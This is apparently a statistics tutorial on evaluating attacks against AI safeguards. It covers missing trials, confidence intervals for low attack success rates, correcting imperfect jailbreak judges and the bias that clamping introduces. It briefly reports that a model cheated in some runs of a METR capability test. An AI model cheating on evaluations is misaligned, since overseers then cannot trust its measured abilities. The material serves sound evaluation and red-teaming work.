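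Knowing why the 40 results are missing would help the team in the example a great deal. Suppose the log showed that the safeguard's own filter had blocked 25 of the requests and that the other 15 had timed out. For the deployed system, only 15 results would then be missing, and the attack success rate would be between 3% and 10.5% (6 to 21 of 200). Even 21 successes is fewer than the 24 without the safeguard, so the safeguard reduced successful attacks on these requests however the 15 timed-out requests would have turned out. The team could reach the same conclusion by confirming that 23 of the 40 were refusals or blocks, because the other 17 could not supply the 18 extra successes needed to match the count without the safeguard. For the model without its filter, all 40 results would still be missing and the range would still be 3% to 23%.

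### Comparing the rules

| Rule for the 40 blanks | Attack success rate | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failed attacks | 3.0% | None would have succeeded |
| Drop | 3.75% | They would have succeeded as often as the measured trials |
| Impute from the run without the safeguard | 3.8% | They would have behaved like measured requests with the same earlier result |
| Rerun | Depends on the new replies | The new trial is a fair substitute for the lost one |
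| Give bounds | 3% to 23% | Nothing |

In the example, the first three rules give figures between 3% and 4%. When more data is missing, the choice of rule can reverse a ranking. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, gave AI agents 39 hacking challenges, three times each, and counted refusals as failures. The number of solved runs below is calculated from their success rates, and the last column shows the effect of dropping refusals.

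| Model | Solved | Refused | Failed otherwise | Success rate, refusals as failures | Success rate, refusals dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93 | 10 | 14 | 79.5% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77 | 39 | 1 | 65.8% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 106 | 0 | 9.4% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 117 | 0 | 0% | No runs left |

Luna is the best of the three GPT-5.6 models and Sol is by far the worst if refusals count as failures. The order reverses if refusals are dropped, and Sol gets a perfect score. Neither ranking is a good measure of hacking ability. Sol's 9.4% mostly measures how often it refused, and its 100% comes from 11 runs that may have been the easiest or the least suspicious. Kassianik and colleagues also look for refusals only among failed runs, so dropping refusals can only raise the score.

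They are careful to attribute Fable's 0% to a policy filter and not to a lack of ability. On their other test, in which agents investigate past security incidents, Sol refused nothing and earned 91.4% of the points. That test is public, and some models could answer part of it from memory, but the result still makes it hard to believe that Sol is incompetent at security work.

Rerunning a lost trial is the only rule that produces new evidence. In *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on the stages of a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system. When a call failed because of a network or service error, they resent the identical prompt with the same settings, and they never used reruns to choose between answers. This rule is sound for technical errors because they are unlikely to depend on what the model was about to write.

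Yang and colleagues also reran runs that ended in a refusal and excluded the refusals from the capability scores. Only 6 of the 648 initial runs on the two stages that produce attack code ended in a refusal, so the overall effect is very small. The effect is larger for Claude 3.7, which had 3 of the 6 refusals. All three occurred in the stage where models write the first version of an attack. Each model had 36 runs in that stage, so the rule affected 8% of Claude 3.7's runs there.

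In an attack test, rerunning refusals would be a mistake because it gives the attack extra attempts. A team that resends a request until some text comes back also measures the attack's success rate only among visible replies, which is close to dropping the refusals.

Rerunning trials with different settings raises a different problem. Li and colleagues recovered most of their cut-off answers by rerunning them with higher token limits, so their final dataset mixes limits of 2,048, 3,072 and 6,144 tokens. They did not select answers based on correctness, and they state that the scores apply to this staged procedure, not to a run with one fixed limit. Such scores are suitable for a claim about what the model can do, but not for one about a product with a limit of 2,048 tokens.

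A rerun can be useful even if it doesn't recover every missing result. Suppose the team in the example resends its 40 blanks once with the same settings, and 30 now return text, including 2 successful attacks. The bounds become 4% (8/200) and 9% (18/200). If the original blanks were technical faults, the safeguard's benefit is no longer in doubt.

Imputation needs more care than the 3.8% in the table suggests. If the team fills in 40 guesses and then calculates a standard error as though it had observed all 200 results, the standard error will be too small. Imputation is more convincing as a stress test, in which the researcher fills in the values least favorable to the conclusion. Temkit had excluded the 7.09% of replies that the parser could not read as "yes" or "no". Filling them all in against the hypothesis reduced the effect from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.025, and filling them all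 in for the hypothesis raised it to 0.32.

Temkit's effect keeps its direction even in the worst case, but only just. The ordinary 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.21, so missing replies created over three times as much uncertainty as sampling did, even though they were only 7% of the data. Temkit argues that the true effect is probably close to 0.17, because the missing replies are unlikely to all shift the result in the same direction. This probably does rule out the extremes, but a moderate bias is still quite possible. Many of the unreadable replies were long conditional answers, which a model might well give on borderline items, and the effect was about twice as large on items where the model was uncertain.

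Bounds need no assumptions, but the team has to calculate them for the quantity it reports. Li and colleagues arranged their tasks in groups of six and also reported the share of groups in which the model made all six decisions correctly:

| GPT-oss 120B | Missing counted as wrong | Missing dropped | Missing counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decisions | 83.46% | 85.29% | 85.60% |
| Groups of six | 34.86% | 38.73% | 36.53% |

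Dropping incomplete groups gives a *higher* group score than assuming that every missing answer was correct. The 185 missing answers are only 2% of the tasks, but they affect 144 of the 1,440 groups. In 120 of those groups, the model had already given a wrong answer, so the group had failed whatever the missing answer was. Dropping them excludes those 120 known failures. The same problem arises in an attack test with several attempts per request. If one attempt succeeded and another came back blank, the model has already failed on that request, and dropping it would make the model look safer.

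### Which choice is cautious

Counting missing trials as failures, which researchers often defend as conservative, is conservative only when failures weaken the claim being made. If a developer claims that its agent can do a job, counting a missing trial as a failure works against the claim, so the agent's true ability is probably at least as high as reported. In a robustness test, the developer claims that attacks rarely succeed, so counting a missing trial as a failed attack supports the claim. The cautious choice in that case is to count missing trials as successful attacks unless the log shows otherwise.

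Tests of dangerous capabilities need the same caution as robustness tests, even though they look like ordinary capability tests. Counting refusals as failures supports the reassuring conclusion that the model cannot do something. A company choosing an agent for penetration testing can accept Fable's 0% as it stands, because an agent that refuses every task is no use to it. But a government can't use that 0% to learn whether Fable could help an attacker who found a way around the filter. In each case, the cautious rule is to count the missing trials against the claim.

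How evaluators count runs without a valid result can greatly change an estimate. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimated a "time horizon" for GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The model cheated in some of the runs. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if those runs count as failures, about 71 hours if they are discarded, and over 270 hours if they count as successes.

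The outcome of these runs doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, and in that sense the result is missing. Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the others. That may be too generous, because a model might be more likely to cheat on tasks it can't solve. Counting them as failures assumes that it could have solved none of them, which may be too harsh. The 11.3-hour figure is cautious for a customer who wants reliable work, but it is the least cautious of the three for someone who worries about what the model could do unsupervised.

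None of the three figures is precise. METR described its June figures as not robust, and it had said in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. But the highest figure is more than 23 times the lowest, though both come from the same runs of the same model. A reader who saw only one figure could not tell how much it depended on how cheating was treated.

The team in the example does not know why 40 replies were blank, so it should lead with the range of 3% to 23% and give the break-even count of 18. It can also report the rate among measured trials, 3.75%, if it states the assumption behind that figure. The range accounts only for the missing results, not for sampling error.

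## Putting an interval on a rate near 0 or 100%

With the safeguard, attacks succeeded in 6 of the example's 160 measured trials (3.75%). The textbook formula gave an adequate interval for 24 successes in 200, but it works badly with only 6 successes and fails completely with none.

### The textbook interval

Suppose an attack has a true success rate $p$ and a team runs $n$ independent trials. The observed rate $\hat p$ scatters around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. When $n$ is large, the scatter roughly follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, so in about 95% of tests

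$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}.$$

The team does not know $p$, so the textbook method puts $\hat p$ under the square root instead. This gives the Wald interval:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}.$$

Substituting $\hat p$ for $p$ does little harm around 50%, where $p(1-p)$ barely changes. Near zero, $p(1-p)$ shrinks almost in proportion to $p$, so if $\hat p$ is too low, the margin of error is also too small.

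For 1 success in 40 trials, the Wald interval is 2.5% plus or minus 4.8 points, which runs from an impossible −2.3% to 7.3%. For 0 in 100, it runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the attack can never work. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both faults in results from a real tool-use test with only 20 questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) The lower end is also negative for one, two or three successes in any test with 14 or more trials, even one with 10,000.

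### Cutting the interval off at zero

For the result of 1 in 40, an analyst might replace the lower limit of −2.3% with 0, so that the interval runs from 0% to 7.3%. Clamping the limit in this way does not change how often the interval contains the true rate, because no true rate lies below zero.

A 95% interval based on the normal approximation can contain the true rate much less than 95% of the time. Suppose the true rate is 2.5% and a team runs 40 trials. There is a 36% chance that no attack succeeds ($0.975^{40} \approx 0.36$), and the interval is then 0% to 0%, which misses the true rate. Over all possible outcomes, the interval contains the true rate in only 64% of tests. Clamping doesn't improve this, because the upper end is too low and clamping changes only the lower end. Clamping also removes the negative number from which a reader might have seen that the approximation had failed.

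An interval's coverage is the share of repeated tests in which it contains the true rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the Wald interval's coverage for many true rates and sample sizes, and found that more trials do not reliably improve it. With a true rate of 0.5%, coverage is 94.5% for 591 trials and 79.2% for 592. The drop comes from tests with exactly one success, which make up about 15% of the total. The upper end of their interval is about $2.96/n$, which is just above 0.5% for 591 trials and just below it for 592, so after the extra trial none of these intervals contains the true rate.

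Brown and colleagues also looked at the conditions that 11 popular textbooks set for using the Wald interval. One condition is that the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5. Even when this holds, coverage can fall to 87.5% or lower in large samples, and nobody can check whether it holds because it depends on the unknown true rate. Earlier papers, including one by Newcombe in 1998, had already found erratic coverage at rates well away from 0 and 100%. Brown and colleagues conclude that people should stop using the Wald interval altogether.

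### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval starts from the same approximation but keeps the unknown $p$ under the square root. Squaring both sides gives

$$(\hat p - p)^2 \le z^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n},$$

with $z = 1.96$. Solving this quadratic for $p$ gives the two ends of the interval. For $x$ successes they are

$$\frac{x + z^2/2}{n+z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z\sqrt n}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{z^2}{4n}}.$$

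The 95% Wilson interval is centred on the rate the team would have observed with about two extra successes and two extra failures. Its ends always lie between 0 and 100%, so they never need clamping. Its coverage is close to 95% for most true rates but can fall below 95% for some.

The Clopper-Pearson interval does without the normal approximation. It uses the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each number of successes in $n$ independent trials. The upper end $U$ is the true rate at which $x$ or fewer successes would have a probability of only 2.5%, and the lower end $L$ is the rate at which $x$ or more would have that probability:

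$$P(X \le x \mid p=U)=0.025, \qquad P(X \ge x \mid p=L)=0.025.$$

If there are no successes, $L$ is 0, and if there are no failures, $U$ is 1. Coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate is. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) reserves the word "exact" for methods with this guarantee and calls the rest approximate. The guarantee makes the interval wider, and coverage is often well above 95%.

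A Beta-posterior interval comes from Bayesian statistics. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior is a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, the updated distribution (the posterior) is

$$\text{Beta}(x+a,\; n-x+b),$$

and the interval runs from its 2.5% point to its 97.5% point. Bowyer and colleagues set $a=b=1$, which makes every rate equally plausible at the start. Brown and colleagues prefer $a=b=\tfrac12$, the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%. Anyone who accepts the prior can say that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in the interval, which is how many people misread an ordinary confidence interval. The method does not promise 95% coverage at any particular true rate.

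The table gives the intervals for 1 success in 40 and for the example's 6 in 160. The last column shows the coverage for 40 trials when the true rate is 2.5%.

| Method | 1 in 40 | 6 in 160 | Coverage (40 trials, true rate 2.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | −2.3% to 7.3% | 0.8% to 6.7% | 64% |
| Wilson | 0.4% to 12.9% | 1.7% to 7.9% | 92% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.06% to 13.2% | 1.4% to 8.0% | 98% |
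| Beta posterior, $a=b=1$ | 0.6% to 12.9% | 1.8% to 7.9% | 92% |

If an attack succeeds in 1 of 40 attempts, all the methods except Wald give an upper limit of about 13%. A developer who used the Wald interval would report that the attack works at most 7.3% of the time.

The lower ends differ more, and the Wilson interval's can be too high. Brown and colleagues show that the interval's coverage falls to about 84% when the true rate is just under $0.18/n$, or 0.44% for 40 trials, because a single success then puts the whole interval above the true rate. A critic who wants to prove that an attack works at least some percentage of the time would therefore do better with the Clopper-Pearson lower end. The problem matters much less to a developer who claims that the rate is low, because that claim depends on the upper end.

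Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 trials. For larger tests, they suggest adding two successes and two failures to the counts and then applying the Wald formula, mainly because this is easy to remember. That shortcut is a poor choice near zero, since for 1 success in 40 trials it gives −0.6% to 14.3%. They call the Clopper-Pearson interval wasteful unless guaranteed coverage is required. A regulator reading a safety claim might well require it, and for 1 in 40 the upper end is only 0.3 points higher than Wilson's.

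SciPy, a standard Python library, calculates all three:

```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest, beta

successes, trials = 6, 160
test = binomtest(successes, trials)
print(test.proportion_ci(0.95, method="wilson"))
print(test.proportion_ci(0.95, method="exact"))  # Clopper-Pearson
print(beta(successes + 1, trials - successes + 1).interval(0.95))
```

### Applying it to the example

The team can report an attack success rate of 3.75% among measured trials, with a Wilson interval of 1.7% to 7.9%. The same method works for rates near 100%, with successes and failures swapped. The safe behaviour survived in 154 of the 160 measured trials, or 96.25%, and subtracting the ends of the first interval from 100% gives an interval of 92.1% to 98.3%.

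Without the safeguard, 24 of 200 attacks succeeded. The Wilson interval is 8.2% to 17.2%, compared with 7.5% to 16.5% from the Wald formula. The difference is small, but if the team uses Wilson throughout, it doesn't have to decide when a count is large enough for Wald.

The interval of 1.7% to 7.9% is valid only if the 40 blank trials would have succeeded at the same rate as the rest. To cover both the blanks and sampling error, the team can take the lower Wilson limit with every blank counted as a failure (6 successes in 200) and the upper limit with every blank counted as a success (46 in 200). The resulting interval is 1.4% to 29.3%. The blanks account for 20 of its 28 percentage points, so finding out what happened to them would narrow it far more than running new trials.

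### No successes at all

If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent attacks all fail is $(1-p)^n$. To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, the team finds the rate at which that chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

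This is the rule of three. For 0 successes in 100 it gives 3%, very close to the exact 2.95%.

| Trials, all failures | One-sided 95% bound | Upper end, Clopper-Pearson | Upper end, Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.37% | 0.38% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.13% |

The Clopper-Pearson figure is higher than the one-sided bound because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no successes, the lower end is 0, so the upper end is a 97.5% bound. Either figure is acceptable if the team chose it in advance and says which it used. If the team reports two-sided intervals for most attacks but switches to the one-sided bound whenever an attack never succeeds, those attacks will look less effective than they should compared with the rest.

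A Beta posterior depends most on its prior when there are no successes. For 0 successes in 30 trials, the Jeffreys prior gives an upper limit of 8.0%, according to the tables in Brown and colleagues. They consider this too low and offer a modified version that uses the Clopper-Pearson limit, 11.6%. The uniform prior gives 11.2%.

By the rule of three, showing that an attack succeeds less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 trials without a success, or about 3,700 with a two-sided interval. If one trial succeeds, the one-sided requirement rises to about 4,700. A model that meets the limit can still fail the test. If the true success rate of the attack is 0.05%, half the limit, the model has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a success. At 0.01% the chance is 74%, so a team should expect to pass only if the model is much safer than the claim requires.

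The 3,000 trials also have to be independent, which 300 requests tried ten times each would not be, and every trial has to be a confirmed failure. If a single trial came back blank and might have been a success, the one-sided bound rises from 0.10% to 0.16%. A judge that misses many successes raises the bound more. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier caught only 10 of the 26 successes that a human annotator found. At that detection rate, the bound from 3,000 trials with no recorded success would be about 0.26%.

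### Tests with few attempts

Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods on simulated small tests of language models, for which they knew the true rate. They drew 100 true rates, spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and generated 200 sets of results for each rate at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The Wald and bootstrap intervals covered the true rate too rarely at every size. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results. If there are no successes, every resample has none either, so the bootstrap interval, like the Wald interval, has zero width. The Wilson and Beta-posterior intervals came close to the stated coverage even in the smallest tests, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

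With 100 questions, the 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, averaged over all rates from 0 to 100%. Most of those rates are far from the edges, where coverage is much worse. At a true rate of 1%, there is a 37% chance of no successes in 100 trials. The interval then has zero width and misses the true rate, so coverage can't be higher than 63%. Attack success rates are often this low.

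The simulation also favoured the Beta posterior, because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior, which guarantees correct average coverage. The Wilson interval did well without that advantage. Bowyer and colleagues also ran simulations with true rates that did not match the prior, and report that the Bayesian intervals generally covered the true rate at least as often as the Wald intervals. They decline to name a sample size above which the Wald interval becomes safe, since the better methods are as easy to use and perform no worse in large tests.

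Some important tests have only ten attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, has a simulated network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. One checkpoint (a saved version) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer one in 6 of 10. The Wilson intervals are 11% to 60% for the older checkpoint and 31% to 83% for the newer one. The observed rate doubled, but a true rate of 45% would be compatible with both results. Comparing the checkpoints requires a test of the difference between their rates, because overlapping intervals do not show that they are equally capable.

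Even so, the three successes show that the older checkpoint can complete the attack. If its true rate were only 11%, an attacker with 20 independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. AISI could have concluded much less from ten failures, because the true rate could still have been as high as 28% by the Wilson method, or 31% by Clopper-Pearson. All these intervals apply only to further attempts on the same network with the same setup, because AISI made all ten attempts on one network.

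## Clamping estimates that fall outside 0 to 100%

Correcting a low attack success rate for judge errors can make it negative, a retention ratio can exceed 1, and a remainder found by subtraction can drop below zero. Clamping the estimate can bias it, whereas clamping the lower end of an interval leaves the interval's coverage unchanged. The bias is most harmful when someone uses the clamped number in a further calculation.

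### Correcting a rate for judge errors

The formula from Chouldechova and colleagues gives the rate that an imperfect judge reports on average. Written with the judge's sensitivity ($Se$), the share of real successes that it flags, and its specificity ($Sp$), the share of failures that it leaves unflagged, it links the observed rate $r$ to the true rate $\pi$:

$$r = Se\,\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi) = (Se+Sp-1)\,\pi + (1-Sp).$$

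Solving it for $\pi$ gives an estimate of the true rate:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{r+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as judges.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 4 of 200 replies, or 2%. The corrected rate is

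$$\frac{0.02+0.95-1}{0.90+0.95-1} = \frac{-0.03}{0.85} \approx -3.5\%.$$

A judge with that specificity should flag about 10 of the 200 replies even if no attack worked. It would flag 4 or fewer by chance only about 3% of the time, so the specificity is probably higher than 95% on these replies. If the team measured specificity on 100 harmless replies and the judge flagged 5, the Wilson interval for the false-positive rate runs from 2.2% to 11.2%. A rate near the lower end would explain the result. Clamping −3.5% to 0 hides this mismatch and gives the best possible safety result.

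Rosin, Cole and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence*, use the same estimator to estimate how many people had antibodies to the coronavirus. They note that the result can fall outside 0 to 100% when the observed rate is below the test's false-positive rate or above its sensitivity, or when the test did worse than guessing in validation. The observed rate was below the false-positive rate in one of their real datasets, from North Carolina. They clamp the result, which is normal practice in their field.

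They also give a standard error that includes the uncertainty about the judge. With $n$ attack trials, $n_1$ validation replies that were real successes and $n_0$ that were failures, it is

$$SE = \frac{1}{Se+Sp-1}\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}+\frac{\hat\pi^2 Se(1-Se)}{n_1}+\frac{(1-\hat\pi)^2 Sp(1-Sp)}{n_0}}.$$

With 200 trials and 100 validation replies of each kind, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, and the unclamped interval runs from −9.2% to 2.2%. This is a Wald-type interval, so its coverage near zero is unreliable. About five sixths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity estimate, so the team would narrow the interval much more by labelling more harmless replies than by running more attacks.

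### How often judges are wrong

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 596 replies. The table gives each judge's recall (another name for sensitivity) and precision (the share of flagged replies that really were successes). Gao's figures imply that the annotators counted 270 successes, or 45.3%. The last column, calculated from the same figures, shows the success rate each judge would have reported.

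| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 52.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3.0% |

A paper could report an attack success rate of 3% or 53% on these replies, depending on which judge it used. The three lowest figures come from small general-purpose models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so this is weak evidence about the best current judges.

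GPT-4, an older but much larger model, did better in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026). On 100 replies labelled by three experts, it missed 13.2% of successes and flagged 4.8% of failures as successes, close to the values in the worked example. A judge that searched for keywords missed the same share of successes but flagged 53.2% of failures. With that judge, the Rogan-Gladen formula would give a negative estimate for any observed rate below 53.2%.

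Even GPT-4's 4.8% comes from 3 of 62 failures, which gives a Wilson interval of 1.7% to 13.3%. If GPT-4 flagged 5% of the replies in a new test, the corrected rate would be 3.9% using the lower end of that interval and −11% using the upper end. A validation set of 100 replies is too small to usefully correct rates near zero.

When attacks usually succeed, judge errors tend to lower the measured success rate, because there are more successes to miss than failures to wrongly flag. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (2026) validated its judge on 120 replies to adversarial audio. The judge missed 13 of 99 successes and wrongly flagged 2 of 21 failures. Correcting for these errors raised the attack success rate from 76.7% to about 87%, with an approximate range of 83% to 95%. With the same judge, an observed rate of 90% would give a corrected rate of 104%.

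Rescoring saved replies with a different judge is an easy way to see whether the choice of judge matters. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) did this for Garak, an open-source program that tests models against many kinds of attack. It compared Garak's default judges, most of which follow fixed rules, with a language model acting as judge. The two disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of replies in six of them. When two judges disagree on a reply, one of them must be wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

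### Correcting with precision

For judges that flag too much, Gao recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. The result is always between 0 and 100% and never needs clamping, which might make the method look safer than Rogan-Gladen.

Multiplying the classifier's success rate by its precision works on Gao's own data, where 52.9% × 0.835 gives 44.1%, close to the annotators' 45.3%. But precision depends on how common successes are. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of failures in Gao's data as successes. If the true success rate were 3%, it would flag about 18% of replies, and most of those flags would be false alarms. Multiplying by 0.835 would give 15%, five times the true rate, while the Rogan-Gladen formula would give 3%. So a precision figure is useful for this correction only if it comes from replies with a similar mix of successes and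 failures.

A precision correction can change which attack looks strongest. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a case in which the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction. The judge's precision must have differed between attacks, because multiplying every rate by the same number could not have changed their order.

### When error rates don't carry over

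The Rogan-Gladen formula needs sensitivity and specificity, which don't depend directly on how common successes are but can still change with the kind of reply. Gao's HarmBench classifier caught nearly all successes, but the one in the comparison by Wan and colleagues missed most of them. The two studies used different replies and definitions of success, and using the sensitivity from one to correct the other would give a badly wrong answer.

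Comparisons between models are especially vulnerable to judge errors. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with the same true success rate that a judge scores at 46% and 60% on average because its error rates differ between them. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that such differences can also reverse the ranking of two attacks.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on ordinary question answering in mathematics and biology. Applying the same set of judge error rates to both models gave the less accurate one a clear lead.

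Fiedler traces the problem to the formula's denominator, $J = Se+Sp-1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On the biology questions, one judge's $J$ was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies every error in the numerator, including any mismatch between the assumed and actual specificity. In simulations with a large enough mismatch, the corrected comparison was worse than the uncorrected one. Fiedler advises measuring $J$ separately for each model before trusting a comparison.

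A team testing a safeguard has the same problem, because the safeguard may change the style of the replies as well as their content. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* applies its correction only to the condition in which it validated the judge.

### A zero from a judge that misses most successes

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, along with the automated check that decides whether each conversation passes. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged nothing, while human review confirmed 23 defects. When the observed rate is 0, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the true rate is. They argue that someone who sees only the 0% can't bound the true rate without human data.

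This is right for their check, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. Another language model had noted possible faults in many conversations, but the check did not use its notes. The check could therefore have had zero sensitivity to the defects in question, in which case it would always return 0%.

The argument is too strong when the judge's minimum sensitivity is known. If a judge catches at least 20% of successes and flags nothing in 100 trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the flagged rate, and therefore about 15% on the true success rate. This bound is weak, but it excludes a true rate of 50%. A team that reports a zero therefore also needs to report a lower limit for the judge's sensitivity.

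### Retention ratios above 1

Suppose a model refuses 12 of 50 harmful requests before an update and 15 of another 50 after it. The retention ratio is 0.30/0.24, or 1.25.

The usual way to put an interval on a ratio is to work with its logarithm, which is closer to normally distributed. For $a$ refusals out of $n_a$ before and $b$ out of $n_b$ after, the standard error is

$$SE(\ln R) = \sqrt{\frac1a-\frac1{n_a}+\frac1b-\frac1{n_b}}.$$

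Here it is 0.33. Going 1.96 standard errors either way from $\ln 1.25$ and converting back gives an interval of about 0.65 to 2.4. The data are compatible with the model losing a third of its refusals or more than doubling them. (The formula treats the two samples as independent. If the team had used the same 50 requests both times, the interval would usually be too wide.)

An analyst who thinks of retention as a share of what was there before might clamp 1.25 to 1. Across many behaviours, this creates a loss out of nothing. If an update changes nothing, the log ratio varies around 0 with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.33. Half the ratios come out above 1 and the analyst cuts them down to 1, while those below 1 stay as they are. The average clamped ratio is

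$$\tfrac12 + e^{\sigma^2/2}\,\Phi(-\sigma) \approx 0.89,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A report covering dozens of behaviours would announce that the model had lost 11% of its safe behaviour on average.

The plain average of the unclamped ratios is also slightly too high, at about 1.06, because a doubling and a halving average to 1.25 rather than 1. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 1.

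A ratio can also exceed 1 when the numerator is supposed to be part of the denominator. *0%, 45%, or 99%* gave a safeguard some information that a real attacker would have hidden from it, either at one stage of its processing or at every stage that could use it. In one test, attack success fell by 26 points when the safeguard had the information at one stage and by 23 points when it had the information at every stage, so the single stage accounted for 113% of the full effect. The paper reports 113% without clamping it and explains that the two changes came from separate runs of a model whose output varies. A reader who saw 100% could easily have concluded that the other stages contributed nothing.

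### Remainders found by subtraction

The negative remainders in the same study come from double counting, so more data would not remove them. Its separate judges for harm and refusal counted 259 of 5,000 replies in both categories, perhaps because a reply can open with a refusal and then give harmful content.

In one test condition with 100 replies, 67 counted as refusals and 45 as harmful. Subtracting both from 100 leaves −12 replies that were neither. The study's direct count shows that 3 replies were neither and 15 were both, and 3 − 15 = −12. Subtraction always gives this difference:

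$$100 - \text{harmful} - \text{refusals} = \text{neither} - \text{both}.$$

A positive remainder can be wrong for the same reason. In another condition, subtraction gives 6 replies that were neither, which is plausible, but the direct count is 9. Someone who corrected only the negative values would miss that error.

Across the 20 conditions in the study's outcome table, replies that were neither harmful nor refusals average 2.0% when counted directly. Subtraction gives an average of only 0.05%, because four of the remainders are negative (−1, −1, −6 and −12). Clamping those four to 0 raises the average to 1.05%. This is closer only because clamping discards part of the double counting, and it is still about half the true share. To get the right number, the team has to keep both verdicts for each reply and count the combinations.

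### What clamping does to an average

Clamping a single out-of-range estimate always brings it closer to the true value, provided that the true value really must lie within the range. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) makes this point about a measure of a classifier's best possible performance, which must lie between 0.5 and 1. The paper's estimates can occasionally fall outside that range, and moving such an estimate to the nearest limit never increases its error. Likewise, the true attack success rate can't be negative, so 0 is closer to it than the estimate of −3.5% is.

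The trouble starts when someone combines several clamped estimates. Suppose an estimate is normally distributed around a true value of zero with standard error $\sigma$. Half the time it is negative and becomes 0, and the positive half stays as it was. The average clamped estimate is

$$\sigma\int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma.$$

Suppose a test covers twenty kinds of harm, no attack ever works, and the corrected rates have independent errors, each with a standard error of 3 points. The raw estimates would average close to zero, with a standard error of 0.67 points. The clamped estimates would average about 1.2%, with a standard error of 0.39 points. The overall clamped rate would therefore usually look like a statistically significant success for the attacker, at about three standard errors above zero. Adding more kinds of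 harm would make this false finding more likely, because the standard error would shrink while the bias stayed at 1.2 points.

A few lines of Python reproduce the result:

```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
raw = rng.normal(0, 3, size=(100_000, 20))    # 20 rates, in points
print(raw.mean())                             # close to 0
print(np.maximum(raw, 0).mean())              # close to 1.2
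```

Clamping can improve each estimate and still make their average worse. When the true value is zero, clamping halves the mean squared error of a single estimate. But it also removes all the negative errors, which would have cancelled positive ones in the average. When all the true values are zero, the clamped average has a smaller mean squared error than the raw average for up to four estimates and a larger one for five or more. With twenty estimates, it is about 3.5 times as large.

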